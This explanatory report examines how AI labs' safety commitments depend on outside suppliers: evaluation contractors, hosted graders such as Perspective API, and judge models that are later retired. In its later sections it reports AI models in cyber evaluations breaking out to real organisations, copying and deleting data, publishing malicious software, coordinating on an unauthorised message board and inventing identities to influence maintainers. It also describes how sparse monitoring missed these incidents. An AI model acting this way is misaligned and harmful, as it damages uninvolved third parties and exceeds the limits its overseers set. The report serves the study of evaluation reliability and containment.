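# Safety commitments that depend on third-party infrastructure the lab does not control

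## What a safety commitment is and which outside services it rests on

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety commitment is a lab's stated promise to test, monitor, protect or restrict those models. Labs keep parts of these promises with their own staff and machines, but they cannot keep other parts without a supplier, which is an outside organisation such as a contractor that runs test machines or a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. A lab can sign a contract with a supplier, but it does not run the supplier's systems and may not be able to inspect them. Researchers who want to check a lab's claims also depend on the lab, because they need access to its models and the lab decides who gets it.

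### What labs promise

Labs publish their commitments in safety frameworks, which explain how they will judge severe risks and what they will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks contained measures against misuse of a released model and some means of holding the company to account. Eleven covered theft of the model, and nine covered when or how often the company would run its tests.

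Safety commitments probably depend most on evaluation before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and labs use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records the company's first Critical rating, for a model that, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model's system card, a lab's public report of its safety tests, repeats the rating (OpenAI, 2026). In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported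 that the company was revising the framework, so its wording may change.

Labs also promise to watch for misuse after release. Most customers send requests through an API, an interface to a model or tool running on someone else's machines, and whoever runs those machines can inspect the traffic. Anthropic (2026) includes on its policy page a monitoring plan from October 2024. The company would first vary the safeguards by type of user. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous content, would read each request, and each answer as the main model wrote it. In a slower check, an inexpensive model would then scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, the company would use a rapid-response procedure to deal with newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that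 developers who release a model for others to download may work differently. When a model runs on the user's own computer, no requests pass through the lab.

Theft would have the same effect, so labs promise to protect the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as approval by more than one person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, included security reviews of vendors and suppliers among its basic measures.

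Review by an outside evaluator is the least settled of these promises. An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of the lab that tests its models or judges its safety claims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a full external review of a periodic risk report only if the report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps to oversee the company can also ask for one. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, though it commissions a roughly yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot with evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A few months earlier, a panel of experts had graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*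 (2026), which found that the leading labs' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both laws, while Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy.

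### From the promise to whoever runs the service

A lab keeps a safety commitment through a control, such as a test, a filter, or restrictions on access to the model's weights. The control runs on a service, such as a network of test machines, which either the lab or a supplier operates. A safety framework states the commitment and often describes the control, but readers may have to look elsewhere to learn which service the control runs on and who operates it.

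The promise "we test for dangerous cyber capability before release" shows how long a chain of dependencies can be. OpenAI commits to running a set of evaluations on every model its framework covers before deployment, and it sorts cyber capability into three tiers. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI cannot measure that directly, so its tests measure proxies. OpenAI mentions third-party evaluations as additional evidence in its passage on testing but names no contractor there.

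Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) has more about the controls, one of which is the capture-the-flag challenge. The lab gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a secret, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve it, and the lab does not prescribe a method. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 40 such challenges. For its later model Mythos 5, it reported results on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. The people who write and maintain a benchmark are therefore the first suppliers a lab depends on. They are also the easiest to do without, since a lab can keep a copy of the tasks if the benchmark's licence and design allow it.

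To run a challenge, the lab needs an evaluation environment, which is the machines, network and software the model works in during the test. It also needs a grader, the software or model that scores the output. A capture-the-flag grader can be very simple because it only has to check whether the model returned the right flag. For evaluations with no single right answer, a lab may use a second model as the grader, possibly through another company's API. The version of that model then matters, because an undated model name can later point to a different system. The provider may offer a snapshot, a dated version that it says it will keep fixed.

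Anthropic ran some of its cyber evaluations in environments from a contractor, Irregular. It used outside partners because they offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone and their tests give an independent view of the model. Anthropic's post does not identify whose machines Irregular used, so the evaluations may well depend on another provider too. Irregular has also tested OpenAI's models, as has the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own simulated networks. Two competing labs therefore get part of their evidence on cyber capability from the same contractor, and a fault in its environments could weaken both labs' claims.

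The other promises lead to different operators.

| Promise | Control | Service | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous cyber capability before release | Capture-the-flag challenges, benchmarks | Evaluation environment, grader | Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute, or the lab |
| Watch for misuse | Classifiers, review of past traffic | The platform that receives requests | The lab on its own API; a host on its own cloud |
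| Protect the weights | Encryption, access controls | Data centres, hardware, security software | The lab, cloud companies, vendors |
| Let outsiders review safety claims | Tests and written assessments | Access to models and internal documents | The lab |

A host is a cloud company that runs a lab's model on its own platform for its own customers, as Amazon does with Anthropic's models on Bedrock. Misuse monitoring on that platform depends partly on the host. Outside review reverses the usual roles, with the evaluator making the safety judgement and the lab supplying the means. For example, the protocols in OpenAI's pilot provide for a secure on-site environment.

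### Four ways a dependency fails

- The service changes without notice. A provider replaces the model behind an API name, and a grader that relies on that name starts to give the same answers different scores.
- The service closes. Google's decision to shut Perspective API takes away a tool that researchers had used to score text for toxicity.
- The service runs but works wrongly. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access in Irregular's environments when in fact they did, and neither company knew until July 2026, although the earliest resulting incident dated from April.
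- The owner refuses access or narrows it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A closed service returns an error, and an evaluator knows at once when a lab turns them away. But a grader that has drifted or an environment with the wrong network settings still returns a score, so someone has to suspect a problem before they look for it.

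### How the evidence can go while the wording stays

The statement "we test for dangerous cyber capability before release" does not mention Irregular, a grader or a network setting. If any of them fails, the statement is still literally true because the lab did run a test, but there may no longer be a reason to believe the result.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and expects the claim to come with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. If a lab claims that its model cannot break into hardened systems because it failed the hardest challenges, the claim assumes that the model could reach the target, that it had the intended tools, that the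 grader would recognise a success, and that the lab released the same model it tested. A supplier may be the only party able to confirm most of this. If the target was out of reach, a strong model would score as badly as a weak one, and the result would not support the claim, even though the claim's wording had not changed.

Labs have a sensible rule for missing evidence. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that if it could not show a model to be safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Under this rule, a lab that loses its testing contractor a week before release should find another or apply the stricter safeguards. The rule works well for closures and refusals, but it does little for a silent change or a malfunction, because the lab still has a score and no reason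 to think that evidence is missing.

Labs could catch such cases later through some clauses in their frameworks. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it says it documents the justification, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The failure of a key supplier would fit on that list, though OpenAI does not give it as an example. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices consistent with its risk reports or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so the public could wait that long to learn that a safeguard had changed. Anthropic's 2025 policy more directly required the company, for its stricter level of protection, to document how models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The main text of version 3.4 has no equivalent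 clause, although in it Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it built under the old standard, and a designated officer reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships.

Outsiders can follow changes in a commitment's wording much more easily than faults in the tests it relies on. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds came near, and anyone can check this by comparing versions of the documents. Anthropic (2026) posts marked-up comparisons for recent versions of its policy. To discover that a grader has drifted or that a test network had a hole in it, someone would have to review the test records or rerun the test with the same environment, grader and model snapshot.

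## Grading tools that change or close

An evaluator can send a model thousands of prompts and have an automated grader score each answer, often between 0 and 1. The evaluator picks a threshold, such as 0.5, counts every answer above it as harmful, and publishes the share of harmful answers as the harm rate. If another company runs the grader, that company can change the harm rate by updating its software, or prevent anyone from repeating the measurement by closing the service.

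### How grader errors enter the score

A grader misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, so the rate it produces depends on its own errors as well as on the model:

observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Here p is the true share of harmful answers, which the evaluator wants to know. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it flags.

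Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Correct flags make up 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of all answers and false alarms make up 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.98%, so the measured harm rate is 2.78%. The owner then retrains the grader, which now flags 80% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones. The measured harm rate falls by about a quarter, to 1.6% + 0.49% = 2.09%, although the model has not changed.

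This kind of drift can also hide a real rise in harmful answers. With the retrained grader, the true harm rate would have to reach about 2.9% before the observed rate returned to 2.78%. A lab could therefore release a model that gives over 40% more harmful answers than the last one and report no change.

An evaluator who knows the grader's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can calculate the true rate as p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). That gives 2% for either version of the grader. But an evaluator who doesn't know about the retraining, and so applies the old error rates to the new score, gets 1.2%. The correction works only if someone has measured the error rates of the version that did the grading.

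### How Perspective API became the standard

Perspective API is the best-documented case of a grader that changed and is now closing. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, describes it on its *Research* page as joint work with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. Since 2017 it has scored short texts for free, mainly to help websites moderate comments. It returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The score expresses the classifier's confidence, so a comment scoring 0.8 is not necessarily twice as bad as one scoring 0.4.

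*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how Perspective API, a moderation tool, became the usual way to measure toxicity in research. It was free, returned results within a tenth of a second and supported 18 languages. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document their commercial APIs, and the *New York Times* used it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

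Benchmarks then made Perspective hard to replace. RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, used it to choose about 100,000 sentences from the web and to score what language models wrote when given the opening of each one. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many models on many tasks, adopted the same test. Anyone who wanted to compare a new model with the published results had to use the same grader.

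### What retraining did to published results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But users could not choose a version or read a list of changes. Jigsaw warned in its announcement group that it could not notify users of every update, so scores might change unannounced.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by using Perspective to rescore texts that already had published scores. In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the 2020 release to 11,676 in February 2023. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%.) Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

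Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a plain sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an IoT product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new version also caught some oddly spelled obscenities that the old one had missed. Retraining probably made Perspective a better moderation tool, but it prevented researchers from comparing new scores with old ones.

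HELM added models over time and kept each model's original score, so it ranked models using toxicity scores that Perspective had produced at different times. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. On HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of outputs that Perspective classes as toxic, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its value of 0.101 but dropped three places because other models had moved past it. The least toxic models barely moved, so the top of the table was fairly reliable.

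Some researchers also mixed versions within a single result. They reused the published labels that sorted prompts into toxic and non-toxic, and rescored only what the models wrote. Pozzobon and colleagues showed that this made models look less toxic than if the same version had scored both. They also rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity that other researchers had published a few months earlier. Its average toxicity, based on the highest score among 25 attempts at each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Scores for other methods changed by different amounts, so researchers could not correct the old results by subtracting a constant.

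These models are long out of date, and toxicity is not one of the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. The experiment is still useful because it held the outputs fixed and changed only the date of grading. Labs rarely publish enough raw outputs for anyone to run the same comparison on a dangerous-capability test.

### What researchers lose when Perspective closes

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. It is not offering direct help with migration.

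Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of research papers and followed citations from datasets to find out who had relied on Perspective. They found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems against it, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training text. The remaining 18 critiqued the tool itself. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a check assigned the same type of use in only about 80% of cases, so the counts for each type are less certain than the total.

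The filtering matters for safety scores because developers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished model. Perspective flags African-American English and harmless writing about gay people too often. If a developer removes everything it flags, the model learns less of that language, and the score cannot show this loss because the grader has the same bias as the filter.

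The formula above also ignores that error rates vary with the text. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective gave significantly higher toxicity scores to German text than to text in other languages. A model that often answers in German could therefore score as more toxic than an equally polite one that answers in English. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of an input, so abuse after that point did not affect the score. Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit.

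Before Perspective shut down, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it and released scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on the same material. But they cannot use the archive to score new text, so they cannot add later models to an old Perspective ranking. The archive also has no scores from the 2020 or 2023 versions, because all its scores date from May to August 2026. Perspective never reported a version number, so each score has only a timestamp, and an update during those months could have gone unnoticed. The release also leaves out the texts themselves, partly for privacy, and some of the originals may disappear.

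Hartmann and colleagues draw ten requirements for a successor from these failures.

| Requirement | What the people who run the grader should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a version that others can cite, and record the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Accept information about who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
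| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Languages | Test and report performance separately for each language |
| Independence | Keep the tool open source, outside any one company's control, and separate from the models it grades |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and record their disagreements |
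| Accountability | Let independent auditors test the tool continuously, and publish the findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder cannot end the service by leaving |

For a lab's safety claims, reproducibility and independence probably matter most. Versioning would have exposed the retraining, and an open tool would have remained available after Jigsaw lost interest in it. Hartmann and colleagues have not built a grader that meets the listed criteria or estimated what one would cost. They also warn that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was unusually open about them, and closed competitors may be worse.

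### When one company's model grades another's

Evaluators who use a second language model as the grader give it a rubric and the tested model's answer, then ask for a verdict, such as whether the answer would really help someone make a weapon. Like any grader, this judge model has a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and both depend on the exact model and the wording of the rubric. If the judge is a commercial model, the company that provides it decides how long it stays available, and that company may compete with the lab whose model is being tested.

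GPT-judge is an early example of a grading model, or judge, that no longer exists. Researchers made it in 2021 by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3 (training it further on examples) to grade answers in a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. When OpenAI shut down the underlying model in January 2024, GPT-judge stopped working too. The test questions are still available, but anyone who wants to grade free-form answers in the original way has to train a new judge and check it against human grades. OpenAI still shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base models, so newer judges can be lost the same way.

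Several popular choices for a judge model are due to be shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 11 December 2026 for the reasoning model o3, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, yet it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. Evaluators need the notice period to run the old and new judges on the same answers and measure how much their verdicts differ. If the old judge shuts down before they do this, they cannot tell whether a lower harm rate comes from a safer model or a more lenient judge.

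OpenAI has also wound down its Evals platform, where customers stored test cases, ran them and graded the results. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows that customers could also test other companies' models there. On 3 June 2026, the company announced that existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October and that the service would shut down on 30 November. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells customers to rebuild their tests in Promptfoo. It warns that some scores may not match across the two systems and advises customers to validate any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a judge model.

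Some customers found the move harder than they expected. As with Perspective, they could save old scores more easily than what they needed to produce new ones. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's user forum, cboisen looked for a way to export a working test but could find only a file of results. Another user explained that such a file doesn't contain enough information to run the test again.

### When a lab buys the toolmaker

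Promptfoo belonged to an independent company until OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company. Labs have taken over at least two other makers of evaluation tools, Humanloop and Neptune, whose customers fared worse than Promptfoo's.

Humanloop helped businesses manage and evaluate AI applications. In its notice to customers, which a user posted as *Tell HN*, the company said it was being acquired and would close its platform on 8 September 2025. Humanloop (2025) later warned that all data would be permanently inaccessible after that date. According to Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, Anthropic hired the three founders and several engineers and researchers but did not technically acquire the company's assets or intellectual property.

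Neptune made software for recording and comparing AI training runs, so it kept the evidence behind results more than it graded outputs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was a user and, citing Neptune's website, that more than 60,000 AI researchers had adopted the software. After agreeing to sell to OpenAI, Neptune gave customers of its hosted service three months to leave and published export and migration guides. It made separate arrangements with customers who ran the software on their own machines. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the hosted service ended on 6 March 2026, and the company then permanently deleted all the data stored there. A researcher who missed the deadline and had no other copy could no longer show how a result came about.

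The terms for Promptfoo are much better. OpenAI (2026) said it would build the technology into its own business platform and keep developing the open-source version. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers. If OpenAI changes its mind, users could still run their tests with a saved copy of the open-source code, but tests that rely on a hosted judge model would need that model as well.

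None of these companies' notices mentions a safety evaluation that depended on its service. But the closures show that customers may get little warning. Neptune gave them about three months, and Humanloop gave them less.

Customers sometimes leave a supplier before its service changes or closes. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI, which had supplied it with training data, after Scale sold a 49% stake to Meta. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its reliance on Scale before the deal, so the sale may not have been the cause.

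### Hosted graders and graders that evaluators can keep

A small research group can use a hosted grader without buying hardware or hiring someone to maintain it, and the owner can update it as language changes. Hosted graders may also perform better. Perspective did badly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that it still beat the academic models it was compared with. Using human graders avoids dependence on a software provider, but they cost more, and long exposure to abusive text can damage their mental health.

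An evaluator who downloads an open-weight grader, one whose weights are public, can run the same version for years, but its mistakes stay too. A frozen copy of the 2020 Perspective would still rate that Indonesian football club as toxic. Detoxify, the most widely used open option, covers seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition into the prompt, but someone then has to track versions of the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier that met both their reproducibility and validity requirements. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest version, so the grader can still change.

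If someone may need to check a safety claim in two years, being able to rerun the same grader is probably worth some loss of grading quality. Evaluators can grade every output with both a saved open-weight model and the best hosted one, and have people label a sample. If the hosted grader's score falls while the saved grader's score stays level, they have reason to check the hosted grader before crediting the model with the change.

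Evaluators can also test a hosted grader for changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, a single changed score shows that it was updated. A judge model's scores may vary from run to run, so evaluators would have to score the set several times and compare averages.

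Working out the new error rates takes much more effort. In the example above, the fall in FPR from 1% to 0.5% would mean about five false alarms instead of ten among 1,000 harmless answers, a difference that chance alone could produce in a fresh sample. An evaluator would need several thousand human-labelled answers to measure the change reliably. Grading everything again with the new version, as Pozzobon and colleagues did for HELM, is often less work, but it is possible only if the lab has kept the original outputs.

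## Evaluation environments run by contractors

Like a faulty grader, a faulty evaluation environment can give an evaluator a wrong score, but it can also let the tested model harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, models from four labs got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run by one contractor, Irregular.

### Why labs hire contractors and turn safeguards off

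Irregular is a small company for the number of labs that rely on it. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those that have worked with the company or used its tests. Few firms can match its skill in building simulated company networks and writing multi-stage attack scenarios based on real cases. One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database.

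Labs want the results quickly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, in which the company runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison.

Labs turn off some safeguards for these tests because the tests couldn't run with them on. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that block hacking requests, including capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running the classifiers from three released models over transcripts of tests that had gone wrong. Every classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), before the end of the instructions, and one trigger is enough to end a session. With the classifiers on, a lab would learn how well they work but not what the model could do for someone who got around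 them. The models in Irregular's tests still had their safety training, but they ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public version.

That left the network settings, which Irregular controlled, to keep the models away from outsiders. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

### How the models reached real organisations

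OpenAI's models, like Anthropic's, were told that they had no internet access, although the machines were online. Anthropic had also told its models that they were in a simulation. When some of the models could not get the flag from the simulated network, they looked beyond it and found real systems.

The later details about Meta and Google come from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal* for those about Google. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts.

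| Lab | Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside organisation's system and read one person's details |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database |
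| Anthropic | Internal research model | Broke into one outside company's systems, then stopped |
| OpenAI | Not named | Broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into a third party's service and changed a website's database |
| Google | A Gemini model | Reached systems at three companies |

In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious impact, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a working company's data. The software that Mythos 5 published was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies, which install new software to inspect it. OpenAI relayed Irregular's finding that the damage in OpenAI's case was limited to the affected site's own data, although Irregular had not finished its audit. Meta has published the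 least. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reported that Meta told reporters its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta's security team later reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, the Gemini case from May and the Meta case from early July. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, found three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

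The companies have not fully explained what each side believed about the internet connection. Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". A misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about the setup, while a misconfiguration suggests that both wanted the machines offline and someone set them up wrongly. OpenAI described tests that should have been isolated from the internet, and Irregular wrote that it had made access available unintentionally. According to EconoTimes, Lahav told Bloomberg in November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and he mentioned time pressure. That supports misconfiguration as the explanation. But Irregular also promised to document each test's setup and agree it with customers to prevent future misunderstandings, so a misunderstanding may also have played a part.

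### What Anthropic's searches found and missed

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and adds that the problems usually started after hundreds of steps. Spot checks are unlikely to catch incidents this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

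The first search was also incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts quickly missed a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found these tests, which included the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs, and moved the earliest known case back by about three months.

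Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations and training runs. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but four is a small sample. The result also doesn't rule out milder cases. In a separate scan of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found several faulty settings that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

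The search covered only Anthropic's records. Martin asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients had the same problem, but the company declined to say (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). By 22 September, Globes had listed Google among the affected labs (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, 2026).

### Two incidents that did not involve Irregular

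Press coverage often lumped these cases together with two other events from the same summer. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on a message board they had no permission to use. In Irregular's environments, the connection was already open, and Anthropic found no sign of its models working together.

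The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access because it wanted them to find their own tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another lab's models. In the worst episode, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The institute found no resulting harm and no escape from the agents' sandbox, the closed computing environment they ran in.

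The institute also caught the problem much faster. The evaluation began on 25 July, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity about an hour later. Irregular's environments had been open since at least January.

Each incident calls for a different fix. Checking the network settings could have revealed Irregular's open connection, but not an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models used. It also would not have helped the institute, whose settings were as intended.

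### Irregular's explanation and its critics

In an account published in August, Irregular said the public disclosures all stemmed from one issue in a single scenario, which it had fixed before Anthropic's announcement. Its engineers had picked a name for a fictional company without realising that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the models the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and most models stayed there, but a few attacked the real site. Irregular argued that the site's security was so weak that the break-in revealed little about any particular model.

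Security specialists criticized Irregular's postmortem. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Irregular had not said how many there were. Woodward also found that the company gave three different explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the domain not being widely known, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after a test has been written. Rechecking names before each run, one of Irregular's proposed fixes, would directly address only the last. Woodward said that an outside reader could not prove any of the account wrong without dates or measurable targets.

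The claim about a single scenario also conflicts with Anthropic's account. Anthropic described a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the January case came from another challenge. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 case and apparently OpenAI's, but not why Mythos 5 published malicious software or why the research model attacked a company it had found by scanning the network. The open internet connection is a more likely common cause.

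Irregular said in its post that it had made sure the affected third parties were notified. The Record reported that the company had not said whether anyone had notified them, which seems unfair. Irregular has also promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but by early November it had not announced a publication date.

### What the pause interrupted

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and also briefly paused its internal ones. By 31 August it had resumed both, so the external pause lasted less than six weeks. Irregular separately paused the evaluations it was running for OpenAI. Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

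When the external tests stop, a lab can still run its own and truthfully say that it tests before release. But it would lose the contractor's wider range of scenarios and the outside check on its judgement. OpenAI's framework treats third-party results as additional evidence, which suggests the company could release a model during such a gap without breaking its written promise. Anthropic did not say whether it had delayed any release.

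A pause in testing is visible, so Anthropic could assume that an untested model was dangerous and protect it accordingly. Tests that ran with an open connection still produced scores, but those scores could be wrong. A model with internet access might find useful tools and score higher than it would in a closed network, or waste hours on the wrong target and score lower. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discussed in its incident reports whether this had affected any published result.

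Some of the tests were also impossible to pass by the time the models left the simulation. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, but runs in these incidents took up to 34 hours. The January model accidentally disconnected its own target from the network. A lab that counted such runs as failures would underestimate its model. Nobody has published how often targets failed in the many runs where the model stayed inside the network.

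### Anthropic's conditions for partners

Before restarting, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to four practices. It says it also follows them internally.

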